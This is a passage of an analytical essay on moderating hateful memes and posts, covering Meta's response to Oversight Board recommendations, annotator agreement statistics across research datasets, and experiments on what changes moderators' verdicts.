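In the emoji ruling, the Board asked Meta to audit the data that trains its hateful conduct classifiers and to keep adding examples of emojis in all languages, including new hateful uses. The Board would consider this done once Meta shared detailed results of a first audit and the improvements it planned. Meta marked the recommendation "Implementing in Full" but promised less. It pointed to its daily updates of the data and said it would consider how to share relevant findings with the Board in confidence.

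Daily updates add recent posts to the training data, but someone still has to audit the labels. If a reviewer wrongly marks a comment like the Irish one as harmless and it enters that data, the next update will train the model on the mistake.

Even so, Board member Owono (2026), in *Meta Action on Emoji-Based Racism is Welcome as World Cup Begins*, counted the audit among the recommendations that Meta was carrying out, and welcomed Meta's promise to monitor hateful emojis around major sporting events. The Board had also asked Meta to coordinate its harassment and hateful conduct policies to protect people whom a hate campaign targets without naming them. Meta replied that it already did this work, which Owono thought fell short of what the Board had intended.

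In the symbol ruling, the Oversight Board wanted Meta to send symbols with several innocent uses to its specialists or give reviewers specific guidance on them. It also wanted regular audits of the symbol lists and an alarm for spikes in wrongful removals. If the alarm revealed many mistakes, the Board expected Meta to change its policies or enforcement.

The two measures would catch different problems. The alarm should go off if a football club adopted a listed symbol and thousands of fans posted it on the same day. If a symbol lost its hateful meaning over ten years, wrongful removals might never rise sharply enough to trigger the alarm, and Meta would need the audit to notice the change. Meta has promised only to look into a better process for the lists. It also told the Oversight Board it would consider giving more guidance to the teams that add symbols to its matching banks.

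According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company has committed to implementing, or exploring whether it can implement, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. On that wording, the 80% includes its promise to look into the symbol lists, so the figure does not show how many recommendations Meta has carried out.

### What first-line reviewers can copy

The Board judged each case in a similar way. It worked out whom the post was about, gathered the cues in and around it, asked what they meant to people who knew the setting, and weighed them together. It also gave reasons, so critics can identify the step they reject, as the minority did with Slavic pride.

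Despite this care, members split on the Kolovrat, the slogan and the faked video. They had months to consider these cases, so some disagreement between reviewers would probably remain even if they had much more time. Of the rulings discussed here, only the one on emojis records no dissent.

Reviewers can use the parts of the Oversight Board's method that need only the post and its context. They can check the parent video, read the caption and ask whether several cues support the same reading, which would have been enough to judge the Irish comment. But before ruling on the slogan, the Board received 2,412 public comments, commissioned outside researchers, drew on linguists and questioned Meta. It published its decision ten months after the posts appeared. A reviewer working through a queue cannot study how thousands of people have used a phrase or estimate whether a post is likely to lead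 to violence.

Relevant information may also lie outside the post. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced a case on 2 December about an Instagram account, since disabled, whose name included a racial slur and whose profile picture showed fascist and authoritarian leaders from Romania's past. Anyone judging a lone rune posted by such an account would want to know about the profile.

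Reviewers could give reasons, but that would take time, which at-scale review is designed to save. If a reviewer removes the Kolovrat post and records only the policy violated, an auditor cannot tell whether the reviewer weighed the caption or only recognised the symbol.

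## How often people agree that a meme is hateful

The Oversight Board's members disagreed about the Kolovrat after months of study, so reviewers working through a queue probably disagree more often. Researchers estimate the rate of disagreement by having several people label the same posts independently and comparing the labels. Counting matches overstates how well people agree on what is hateful, because most posts are harmless. Two people who call almost everything harmless will agree on most posts even if they never label the same post hateful.

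### Correcting for chance

Suppose two raters review the same 100 memes and each marks ten as hateful, but only five memes are on both lists. They agree that five memes are hateful and 85 are harmless, so their raw agreement is 90%, even though they disagree about ten of the 15 memes that at least one of them marked.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction. It compares the raters' agreement with what they would reach by chance if each marked the same number of memes but picked them at random:

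kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both raters would call a meme hateful 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time and harmless 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

If the raters had each marked 50 memes as hateful and still disagreed about ten, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, so it means little unless you know how many memes the raters called hateful.

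Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For the two raters with ten memes each, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when there are more than two raters or when each rater saw only some of the items, because Cohen's kappa compares two people who labelled the same items. Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others, for example on a scale from "definitely hateful" through "not sure" to "definitely not hateful".

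The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), an audit of hateful AI-generated images of non-human characters with human traits, two annotators gave the same label to 96.0% of the images, but alpha was only 0.562. These figures imply that the annotators called about 5% of the images hateful, so they would have agreed on about 91% by chance.

### The Hateful Memes dataset

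Facebook researchers released the Hateful Memes dataset in 2020, and it became the standard test for software that detects hateful memes. Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. After removing duplicates and images that were not memes, they had 162,000 left.

Annotators from an outside company then discarded memes that were not in English or that contained other forbidden material, such as nudity or calls to violence. They also discarded memes with slurs, because a slur is hateful whatever picture it appears on. This left about 46,000. To avoid copyright problems, the annotators rebuilt the memes on stock photographs that preserved their meaning, and dropped those for which they could not find a suitable photograph.

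A different set of annotators rated the rebuilt memes from 1 (definitely hateful) to 3 (definitely not hateful). They had four hours of training on the researchers' definition of hate speech and three practice rounds with feedback. The paper gives the number of ratings per meme as three in one place and five in another. The majority decided most labels. If the annotators were badly split, experts decided, and if the experts disagreed too, the researchers discarded the meme. Annotators then made benign confounders for the hateful memes where they could. They spent an average of 27 minutes on each of the 10,000 memes in the finished dataset.

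Agreement between the annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.68. Agreement on the dataset itself is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers removed the memes that even the experts disagreed on. But they also removed memes containing slurs, which would have been among the easiest to agree on.

The researchers also asked new annotators to label the test memes, and their answers matched the reference labels 84.7% of the time. This figure measures how often trained non-experts gave the same answer as earlier annotators and an expert who had double-checked the test set, so it isn't the limit of human understanding. Half of the test memes were hateful, so chance agreement was 50% and 84.7% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.69. The new annotators therefore agreed with the reference labels about as well as the original annotators had agreed with each other. A model that scores above 84.7%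 is better than these people at predicting the reference labels, but whether it is also better at judging hate depends on how accurate those labels are.

### The same memes in five countries

All the memes in Facebook's dataset came from American groups. In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) tested whether people in different countries would judge the same memes differently. They took 45 picture templates from a meme website, along with captions users had written for them. The memes were about religion, nationality, ethnicity, transgender people, the police and feminism. They used software to translate the English captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. This produced 300 memes, each in all five languages.

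The researchers recruited 445 people in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They gave everyone the United Nations' definition of hate speech and some examples. At least five people from each country labelled each meme in their own language, and the majority decided that country's label.

On average, two countries' labels matched on 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the United States and India least often, on 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44% of the memes. American raters called 51% of the memes hateful, and Chinese raters 63%.

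Only the German raters considered the meme captioned "just in time for new year in cologne" hateful. People filed about 1,200 criminal complaints over events in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a national argument about refugees. A rater in Mexico who had never heard of them would have had little reason to object to the caption.

Any two groups of five people will disagree about some memes. To estimate how much of the disagreement was due to nationality, the researchers repeatedly formed groups at random from the raters of all five countries. Two such mixed groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. Agreement between groups from different countries was about five percentage points lower on average, and 12 points lower between the United States and India. Germany's agreement with the United States, Mexico and China was not significantly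 lower than that of the mixed groups.

People from the same country also disagreed a lot. Alpha ranged from 0.39 among the Mexican raters to 0.47 among the Americans. If individual Americans labeled memes hateful about as often as their majority did, two Americans would have agreed on roughly 73% of the memes, which is about how often two countries' majorities agreed. A platform that hired all its reviewers in one country would still have most of the disagreement.

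Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain why the two countries' labels differed. In 54% of cases, the explanation involved sensitivity towards minorities or social norms. For example, one person thought Americans would see a meme as mocking a person of colour but Indians would not, because brown people are not marginalised in India. Another 31% of cases involved history, politics or stereotypes that exist in only one of the countries. Translation errors accounted for 5%, and the remaining 10% had no clear cultural explanation.

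This is decent evidence that culture matters, but it probably overstates how much. The seven people knew they were explaining a difference between two countries, which made a cultural answer more likely. The countries' raters also differed in other ways, such as age. 74% of the Mexican raters were in their twenties, compared with 29% of the Americans, so some of the gap between those two countries could be generational.

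The American and Chinese labels matched least often on memes about transgender people, at 42%. This category is very small, so 42% means eight of 19 memes.

The researchers also gave the memes to five large vision-language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They varied the model, the language of the meme and whether the caption also appeared in the prompt, which made 50 combinations. In 42 of them, the model agreed more with the American labels than with any other country's. Writing the prompt in another country's main language did not reliably help, and naming the country in the prompt mostly reduced agreement with that country's raters. The match with American labels could partly come from a tendency to label few memes hateful, rather than a bias toward American views, because the American raters used that label least often.

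Training on local labels worked better. When the researchers trained a smaller model on the Indian labels, its agreement with those labels rose from 62% to 69%. For each country, the version trained on that country's labels agreed with its raters best. A model can therefore learn one country's judgement from a few hundred labels. This is useful to a platform that wants to apply that country's judgement, but a platform may also do so without meaning to, which is a problem.

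### Near-perfect agreement on Arabic memes

Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues (2026), in *AHA-MEMES*, reported much higher agreement. They collected Arabic memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X, and three native speakers from an outside company labelled 5,000 of them. The annotators chose one or more types of attack, such as mockery, slurs or dehumanisation, for each meme they judged hateful, and marked the rest as humour, sarcasm or something else.

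Annotators agreed most on whether a meme was hateful (average kappa 0.91), less on the type of attack (0.75) and least on the type of harmless content, such as a joke or sarcasm (0.67). This pattern suits moderators, because removal depends on whether a meme is hateful. The type of attack matters less, although it could matter under a policy like Meta's, which protects some groups only from the most serious attacks.

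The paper does not make it entirely clear how many memes these scores cover. It says that three annotators labelled the dataset, but it also calls the 1,000 test memes the "triple-annotated gold subset", which suggests that the other memes may have had fewer annotators.

Words like "moderate" don't help readers compare these scores, because papers apply them differently. Kiela and colleagues call their kappa of 0.68 moderate, while Kmainasi and colleagues describe all of their scores, including one of 0.67, as substantial to near-perfect.

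### Why the Arabic raters agreed so much more

The 0.91 is a kappa between individual annotators, while the 74% is raw agreement between majority labels. Putting them on the same scale makes the gap wider. The Arabic annotators called 37% of the memes hateful, so a kappa of 0.91 means that two of them gave the same label to about 96% of the memes. The nearest equivalent to that kappa in Multi3Hate is an alpha of 0.39 to 0.47 among people from the same country, so neither the choice of statistic nor nationality explains the gap.

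Training probably explains much of the difference in agreement. The Arabic annotators received written guidelines in two languages and went through several rounds of training, during which the researchers also refined the guidelines. The Multi3Hate raters received a definition and a few examples.

*MOMENTA* (2021), a study of harmful memes, shows how much difference such preparation can make. Its annotators first labelled two samples of 100 memes for harmfulness, with a kappa of only 0.24 on one and 0.27 on the other. After they discussed their disagreements and labelled the same memes again, kappa rose to 0.70 and 0.71. Some of this rise must come from people remembering what they had just agreed on. But kappa was still 0.68 on both full datasets, which were much larger, so the annotators seem to have learned a shared standard that they could apply to new memes.

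The gain is smaller when people agree fairly well from the start. In *MemeCLIP* (2024), a study of memes about LGBTQ+ Pride, kappa for hate rose from 0.66 in a trial run to 0.74 in the final phase.

Agreement also depends on who the raters are. Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hate*, had two experts and a trained non-expert relabel 2,030 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset. They judged whether each meme was uncivil, meaning rude in tone, and whether it was intolerant, meaning that its content attacked a group or threatened pluralism. Kappa between the experts was 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but between either expert and the non-expert it was only 0.37 to 0.42. All three rated the same memes, so the difficulty of the memes cannot explain the difference. The procedure may explain some of it. After a first round and a meeting to align their interpretations,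 the annotators relabelled only the memes on which the two experts had disagreed. This gave the experts a chance to settle their differences, but memes on which only the non-expert had differed were not relabelled.

Experienced raters do not always agree. *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) used experienced annotators instead of crowd workers to label tweets with text and images, and their agreement (kappa) was still only 0.40. They had to separate hateful tweets from counterspeech and reclaimed slurs, which is hard when they know little about a tweet's author. They agreed more on implicit hate than on explicit hate. One explanation the paper offers is that the instructions covered implicit hate at greater length because the researchers had expected it to be difficult to label. If so, better instructions can more than make up for the difficulty of the material.

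Agreement still varies with the material. Annotators for *Deciphering Implicit Hate* agreed less on tweets whose hatefulness depended on both image and text than on those where the text alone was enough. In AnimalFarm, annotators rarely disagreed about images with a noose or a slave market, but they did disagree about colours and clothing that might be a hateful reference.

Bui and colleagues made their set difficult on purpose. Two people labelled each candidate meme in a pilot, and the researchers chose a final set of 300 in which a fifth of the memes had split their pilot raters. They also removed memes whose captions seemed hateful without the picture. The 74% is therefore not an estimate of how often countries would disagree about the memes in an ordinary feed. Kmainasi and colleagues used a language model to find likely hateful memes among 71,000 candidates. This may have favoured memes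 that are obvious enough for software to recognise, although they did not test that.

AHA-Memes and Multi3Hate differ in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show how much of the gap each factor explains. The best evidence is for training and clear rules, because in MOMENTA the same people agreed more after they had talked.

Agreement also depends on how the guidelines define "hateful". Under the Arabic guidelines, annotators should mark a meme as not hateful if it is insulting but has no protected target, and should allow attacks on terrorist organisations. These rules prevent many disagreements. Without them, one rater may judge how rude a meme is while another judges whether it attacks a group. Herrmann and colleagues found that 13% of their memes were uncivil but not intolerant and 6% were intolerant but civil, so a rater who took "hateful" to mean uncivil would disagree with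 one who took it to mean intolerant on about one meme in five.

### Matching posts to Facebook's guidelines

Moderators need to know whether a post breaks a particular rule, which is a narrower question than whether it is hateful. *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement on the narrower question, using text posts and the 41 hate speech guidelines that Facebook listed in November 2022.

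Graduate students searched existing datasets for hateful sentences that matched each guideline. Some guidelines had very few matches, so the students wrote more examples or had a language model generate them. Several students needed help to understand the policies. One student searching for mockery of hate crime victims got stuck because people who mock them rarely use the words "hate crime". The student made progress only after teammates suggested searching for particular crimes, such as lynching. Other students then checked whether each sentence matched its guideline. The researchers also used software to find harmless sentences that resembled the hateful ones, and students checked whether these were relevant to the guideline.

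Alpha was 0.521 for the hateful sentences and 0.809 for the harmless ones, but raw agreement was almost the same, at 89.64% and 91.15%, so the gap in alpha doesn't show that the hateful sentences were much harder to judge. Alpha probably differed because of how the sentences were chosen. A person had already picked the hateful sentences to fit the guidelines, so the checkers accepted most of them and chance agreement was high. Software had picked most of the harmless sentences, and the checkers probably rejected more of them. Neither alpha measures how often people would agree on posts straight from a review queue, which nobody has already matched to the guidelines.

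Zheng and colleagues removed a sentence if even one checker thought it did not match. This is reasonable for a test of whether software follows the rules, because the answers should be clear. But it leaves out the posts that moderators find difficult, so a system could get a perfect score and still judge borderline cases poorly.

### Whether disagreement is a mistake

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two approaches researchers must choose between when collecting labels. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one given rule and set aside their own views. In descriptive labelling, each rater gives their own judgement, so the labels work like survey answers.

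Suppose three people label the meme of Danes as pigeons. A prescriptive question would be whether the post compares people with an animal that their culture looks down on. If the raters disagree, someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, and the researchers should fix the training or the wording. A descriptive question would be whether the raters find the meme hateful. If they disagree about that, the researchers have learned that people see the meme differently and don't need to correct the disagreement.

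*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommends prescriptive guidelines for a dataset that will be used for content moderation. That makes sense, because a platform has promised its users one set of rules. But no rule removes judgement completely, and honest raters from different cities might still disagree about whether comparing someone to a pigeon is an insult.

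Some researchers object to treating a single label as the truth. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) treats every label as a valid expression of the rater's perspective. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) warns that majority labels can hide real uncertainty and teach models to repeat the majority's view. It favours keeping the individual labels or recording their proportions. Recorded as a proportion, a meme that three of five raters found hateful would be labelled 60% hateful. A model trained on such data could send a similar meme to a human reviewer instead of deleting it.

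The objection to this approach is that raters also disagree by mistake, for example when one of them overlooks the caption on the pigeon meme. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) separates differences of opinion from errors caused by inattention or misunderstood guidelines, and *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) also attributes some variation to misinterpretation.

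A platform may not want to adopt an annotator's opinion, even if it is sincere. For *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues had 109 crowd workers label tweets sent to women in public life. The workers' politics, personality and sexist attitudes all affected how often they called a tweet hate speech and how often they agreed with experts. Someone studying public opinion would want to keep the sexist workers' labels, but a platform that has banned misogyny has less reason to use those labels to define it.

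One way to tell opinion from error is to ask the same person twice. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people who spoke both German and English label 96 short texts, half in each language, and then label them again two to eight weeks later. The 22 raters who passed every attention check gave the same label both times to 74.5% of the texts on average, with a kappa of 0.49. The most consistent rater repeated 91.6% of their labels and the least consistent 20%. Changing the language of a text between rounds did not make the raters less consistent.

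Two different raters agreed on 64.2% of the texts, and individual raters gave the same answer 74.5% of the time when labeling a text again. If all the raters had held the same views and differed only through inconsistency, two of them should also have agreed about 74.5% of the time. Inconsistency alone could therefore account for about 25 of the 36 percentage points of disagreement, leaving about ten for lasting differences between people. This is a rough calculation from a small study of text posts, and the raters had minimal instructions because the researchers wanted their personal views. Abercrombie and colleagues cite an earlier study of abusive language in which more closely supervised experts repeated their labels with a kappa of 0.89.

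Still, these raters often changed their labels a few weeks later, which makes it harder to justify treating each label as a considered perspective or a single reviewer's decision as the correct answer. Majority labels were more stable and stayed the same for 88.4% of the texts.

Having each rater label a post twice can also show how to handle that post. If each rater gives the same answer both times but the raters disagree with each other, they have different views, and training them to pay more attention won't help. If individual raters change their answers, the post is probably ambiguous and needs more context.

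### Agreeing on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but the standard may be wrong or the raters may lack facts they need. In the Burmese case, four of Meta's reviewers agreed on a reading of the disputed word that the Oversight Board later rejected. A fifth reviewer with the same misunderstanding would just have made their decision look more reliable.

Abercrombie and colleagues had new raters label texts that two annotators had originally labelled with almost perfect agreement. The new raters' majority view matched the original labels on only 71.7% of the texts, with a kappa of 0.44. The original pair may still have been right, but their agreement with each other doesn't prove it.

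Raters who share a definition of hatefulness can agree with one another and still disagree with raters who use a different definition. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) relabelled memes from five existing datasets under one common scheme. Its experts agreed closely (kappa 0.81), but their labels differed from the old ones for between 2.26% and 36.54% of the memes, depending on the dataset. The paper attributes this mainly to differences in how the datasets had defined the task. A model that perfectly reproduced the old labels of the dataset with the most changes would be wrong on more than a third of its memes under the new scheme.

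Training can raise agreement in the same misleading way. If a trainer tells three annotators that nobody looks down on pigeons, all three will probably clear the meme about Danes, and their kappa will be high. Someone outside the group has to check the verdict to find the mistake, preferably someone who knows how Danes in the resort understand the meme.

### What platforms disclose about their reviewers

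Almost all of these figures come from researchers' datasets. Even the Hateful Memes scores, which Facebook's own researchers published, come from annotators hired to build a dataset. Those annotators were trained on one definition, and their disputed memes went to experts. A reviewer on the live platform, by contrast, has to apply the full policy to whatever comes up in the queue.

Meta should know from its weekly audits how often auditors overrule reviewers, but the Oversight Board's emoji ruling doesn't include that rate. Appeal results are a poor substitute because users mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. The successful appeals over the Colombian cartoon show that adding it to the bank was a mistake, but not how often two reviewers would agree on an ordinary post.

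A raw agreement rate would not be enough either. Zheng and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of online speech is hate speech. If two reviewers each flagged ten of 1,000 posts and only five were the same, a platform could truthfully report 99% agreement, although kappa would be about 0.5. Posts in a review queue break the rules more often, so the raw rate should be less misleading there. To let outsiders judge how well reviewers agree, a platform would have to send a random sample of posts to two reviewers who can't see each other's decisions, then publish kappa for each language and policy and the share of posts each reviewer flagged.

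## What changes a moderator's verdict in experiments

Agreement figures measure how often reviewers differ, but not what would change a reviewer's verdict. To find out, researchers vary one part of the review task, such as the wording of a post or the notes beside it, and compare the verdicts. Almost all of these experiments used written posts, so their results may not hold for memes.

### Hiding or softening the words

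Reading hate speech all day can leave moderators anxious or traumatised. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could shield them from some of it without making their decisions worse. They recruited 80 Korean speakers, with an average age of 24, through their university's online communities and by emailing forum moderators. Only 11 had moderated before. Each participant played a moderator at a fictional news site and decided whether to keep or delete each of 100 real comments, half of them hateful.

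The researchers split the participants into four groups of 20. The control group read the original comments, with the target and the offensive words marked. For the second group, a grey box covered the target, such as "women" in "Korea's downfall is once again caused by women". The third group read comments that a language model had softened, for example by replacing "downfall" with "embarrassing moment". The last group started with both changes but could click to see the original words.

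All three altered versions made the hateful comments seem milder. The control group rated their severity at 3.94 out of 5 on average, and the other groups between 3.56 and 3.66. That could matter under a policy like Meta's, where a reviewer sometimes has to decide how serious an attack is.

The changes had no clear effect on what participants deleted. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group. Recall was 62% in the control group, 54% with hidden targets, 67% with softened wording and 71% with both changes and the option to click, but these differences were not statistically significant. With 20 people per group and individual recall ranging from 1% to 100%, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. It is plausible that hiding targets lowers recall, because a reviewer who cannot see whom a comment attacks cannot check whether the target has a protected characteristic.

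In interviews, participants who could see the original wording often said they looked for explicit insults. Some who read softened comments said they paid more attention to the overall content. Reading this way might help moderators recognize coded hate, but the experiment did not test this.

Softening the comments also increased the time people took to judge all 100, from 18 minutes to 26. Mood and fatigue still worsened about equally in all four groups. Park and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which blurring images or turning them grey improved moderators' mood without reducing accuracy. A grey version of the pigeon meme would still be readable, but a heavy blur would hide the birds that make it an insult.

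### Marking the hateful part

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) added information to posts. They recruited 100 native English speakers through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks. The paper calls them moderators, but the researchers selected them for a mix of ages, genders and countries, not for moderation experience. Each judged about 63 posts as hateful or not.

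In one of the experiment's seven settings, participants saw only the post. In the others, they also saw tags on phrases that expressed an intent (such as a threat or derogation), tags on words for social groups, a classifier's confidence in its verdict, or a random version of one of these.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post only | 67% | 27 |
| Intent tags | 79% | 33 |
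| Random intent tags | 66% | 38 |
| Group tags | 68% | 34 |
| Random group tags | 64% | 40 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 32 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 34 |

The researchers report that intent tags allowed people to outperform classifiers by 12.9%. This is a relative difference, since people with tags were 79% accurate and the classifier was 70% accurate, a gap of nine percentage points. People with tags were also 12 points more accurate than people who saw only the post, which is a more useful comparison for a platform deciding whether to show tags. A classifier may benefit from tags as much as people do. When Carvallo and colleagues trained one on posts with intent tags, it scored an F1 of 79.1% on test posts from the same dataset.

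A tag that marks a phrase as a threat almost reveals the answer, so participants may have followed the tags without thinking much about the posts. The results with random tags are some evidence against this. If participants had trusted every tag, random tags should have made them much less accurate, but their accuracy was almost the same as with no tags. They took 11 seconds longer per post, perhaps because they were trying to make sense of the tags. However, a tag that marks a harmless word as a threat is easy to dismiss, so plausible but wrong tags would be a harder test.

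Five senior moderators had reviewed the posts beforehand, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed, so the experiment cannot show whether tags help with posts that experienced moderators disagree about.

Calabrese and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on professional moderators. For a post that reads "Danes are pigeons", a generic explanation would quote the rule against comparing people to animals. A structured explanation would mark "Danes" as the target and "are pigeons" as a dehumanising comparison. Twenty-five Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts: 800 with no explanation, 800 with generic explanations and 800 with structured ones.

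Structured explanations cut the average decision time of about 18 seconds per post by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, which would save about 35 minutes over eight hours of such posts. Generic explanations made no measurable difference. In a survey afterwards, 80% of the moderators said that they had looked at the generic explanations only when in doubt, and 12% said that they had ignored them. This is unsurprising because experienced moderators already know the rules and need help finding the part of the post that breaks one.

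With structured explanations, nine moderators sped up significantly, 13 showed no clear change and three slowed down. All three who slowed down had seen the structured explanations in their first batch, when they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts, so the explanations may not have caused the slowdown.

Accuracy did not change significantly with either kind of explanation. The researchers included deliberate errors to imitate a fallible model. A tenth of the posts broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation, and another tenth broke no rule. The harmless posts were the better test of whether explanations misled moderators, because a moderator who trusted a wrong explanation of a hateful post would still correctly remove it. Moderators were no less accurate on the harmless posts when they saw explanations. Crowd workers may be easier to mislead. Calabrese and colleagues cite a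 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues in which wrong explanations could change crowd workers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

People wrote the structured explanations because the best model available to the researchers scored an F1 of only 53% at producing them. Newer models may do better, but a platform would have to check that before expecting the same time savings. Memes pose another problem, because a caption like "The Danes are back for the summer" contains no hateful phrase to mark.

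### Discussing posts about the war in Tigray

Reviewers may also change their verdicts when they have to defend them to one another. Researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studied this in *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content* (2025), using posts about the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. According to DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*, the researchers wanted to know what moderators need besides language skills, why experts disagree and how best to resolve their disagreements.

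Co-author Ali (2026), in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions*, describes the seven experts as activists, journalists and a former content moderator. Between them they knew Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. Over four months, they labelled 340 posts from a collection of 5.5 million on X. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes the procedure. The researchers wrote a codebook based on X's policies and gave the experts three weeks to learn it. The experts then reviewed 55 random posts a week, in no more than an hour to limit their distress, and met to discuss those they had labelled differently.

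The seven experts disagreed on 71% of posts at first, and on 40% after five meetings. The first figure may make them look more divided than they were. If all seven rated a post and one dissenter was enough to count as disagreement, they would disagree on about 70% of posts even if each gave the usual answer 84% of the time.

The drop to 40% seems to be in how often the experts disagreed on a later batch of posts before discussing it, because they chose a final label for each disputed post after discussion. At 55 posts a week, the 340 posts make about six batches. On this reading, the experts had learned to judge new posts more alike, as the annotators in *MOMENTA* did. The 40% could instead be how often they still disagreed after discussing the posts, which would mean that discussion left many disputes unresolved.

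Some of the experts' disagreements came from gaps in knowledge. allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* describes an Amharic post that translates as "Clean the cockroaches". Anyone who knew that the Ethiopian government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches could recognise the post as a call to violence. One expert who had been in Tigray during the communications blackout missed it, while another who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts during the war spotted it quickly. Besides knowing the language and the region, the experts needed to have seen how people were using the insult online.

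The experts also disagreed about "woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Eritreans use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party. During the war, the government's side often used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. The experts learned about these different uses when they discussed why they had not given a post the same label. As with the Burmese word for China, the verdict could depend on whether the post attacked an institution or a people.

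The researchers also compared the labels the experts agreed on in meetings with those a majority vote would have produced, and 51% of the majority-vote labels were different. This figure probably covers only the disputed posts, since a vote and a discussion should give the same result when everyone already agrees. If so, a platform could change about half of its disputed verdicts by switching from a vote to a discussion.

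### Whether discussion produces better answers

The 51% does not show which labels were right, because the researchers had no separate set of correct answers. In the cockroach case, discussion had a clear advantage because it let the better-informed expert tell the others how the government's supporters used the word, a fact that outsiders can check. A vote would let two people who had never come across the insult outvote one who had.

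The experts struggled to agree on questions that no such fact could settle, such as whether some posts were dehumanising. A group can resolve a question like that by deferring to its most confident member. Iyer reports that one annotator sometimes persuaded all the others. That person may have known something the rest did not, or may just have argued harder.

Researchers could separate the two by asking each expert for a private verdict after the meeting and again a few weeks later, since someone who had only gone along with the group might return to their earlier answer. They could also give the same posts to a second group. If groups that had never met kept reaching the same conclusions, strong personalities would be a less likely explanation. The DAIR team did record the reason for each disagreement, which could at least help an outsider pick out the disputes that depended on checkable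 facts.

People who take part in such discussions tend to value them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) reports interviews with annotators who had labelled posts about conflicts, including a group from Sudan who did so while their own country was at war. The annotators consistently named the discussions among the most valuable parts of the project, because people from different professions had to explain how they had reached opposite conclusions. They also concluded that their experiences and ideology inevitably influenced their judgement. Their praise is not evidence that the final labels were more accurate, and people who all share the same loyalties could persuade each other to accept a biased verdict. Mixing professions may help, since in the Tigray study journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and activists who worked with local communities seemed better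 at spotting slurs.

The DAIR researchers also interviewed 15 commercial content moderators who had worked in African markets. Iyer calls them former moderators, while Ali calls them current ones. The outsourcing company that hired them to work for a large platform tested their cultural knowledge with questions about public figures and events, whose answers anyone could look up. Because of staff shortages, they often had to judge posts in languages or dialects they did not know.

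The company settled disagreements by majority vote. The interviewees said this meant the largest ethnic or gender group always won, whether or not it was right. The platform's representatives usually had the final say, and moderators who objected to a policy rarely achieved anything. "We turn [moderators] into robots," one quality analyst told the researchers.

The company also penalised moderators whose accuracy rates stayed below its standard. Accuracy here means matching the verdict the company expects, so a moderator who recognised an insult that others had missed could lose money by saying so. The pressure to conform was probably stronger in these jobs than in DAIR's meetings. The researchers' recommendations include ending the harshest penalties and holding frequent meetings where moderators can disagree "without fear", according to allAfrica.

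No platform could hold a meeting about every post. The experts had no time limit, and even an hour for 55 posts is over a minute each, not counting discussion, compared with about 18 seconds for Snapchat's moderators. But a platform could hold meetings about the words and symbols that keep causing disputes. An hour spent discussing what "woyane" means to different groups could inform thousands of later decisions.

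### Seeing someone else's verdict first

Some platforms rely on a second reviewer instead of a meeting. A second reviewer is useful mainly for catching the first one's mistakes, so the two need to judge independently. Suppose each reviewer judges 10% of posts wrongly. Both will be wrong on only 1% of posts if their mistakes are unrelated, but on 10% if the second always copies the first.

The best evidence on how an earlier verdict affects reviewers comes from police work. In *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026) worked with two Dutch police specialists who classify suspected images and videos of child sexual abuse. A colleague had already classified all the material. Each specialist reviewed 1,000 items without seeing earlier votes, then 1,031 others with the votes visible. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.67 with the votes hidden and 0.89 with them visible,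 and disagreement fell from about 11% to 3%.

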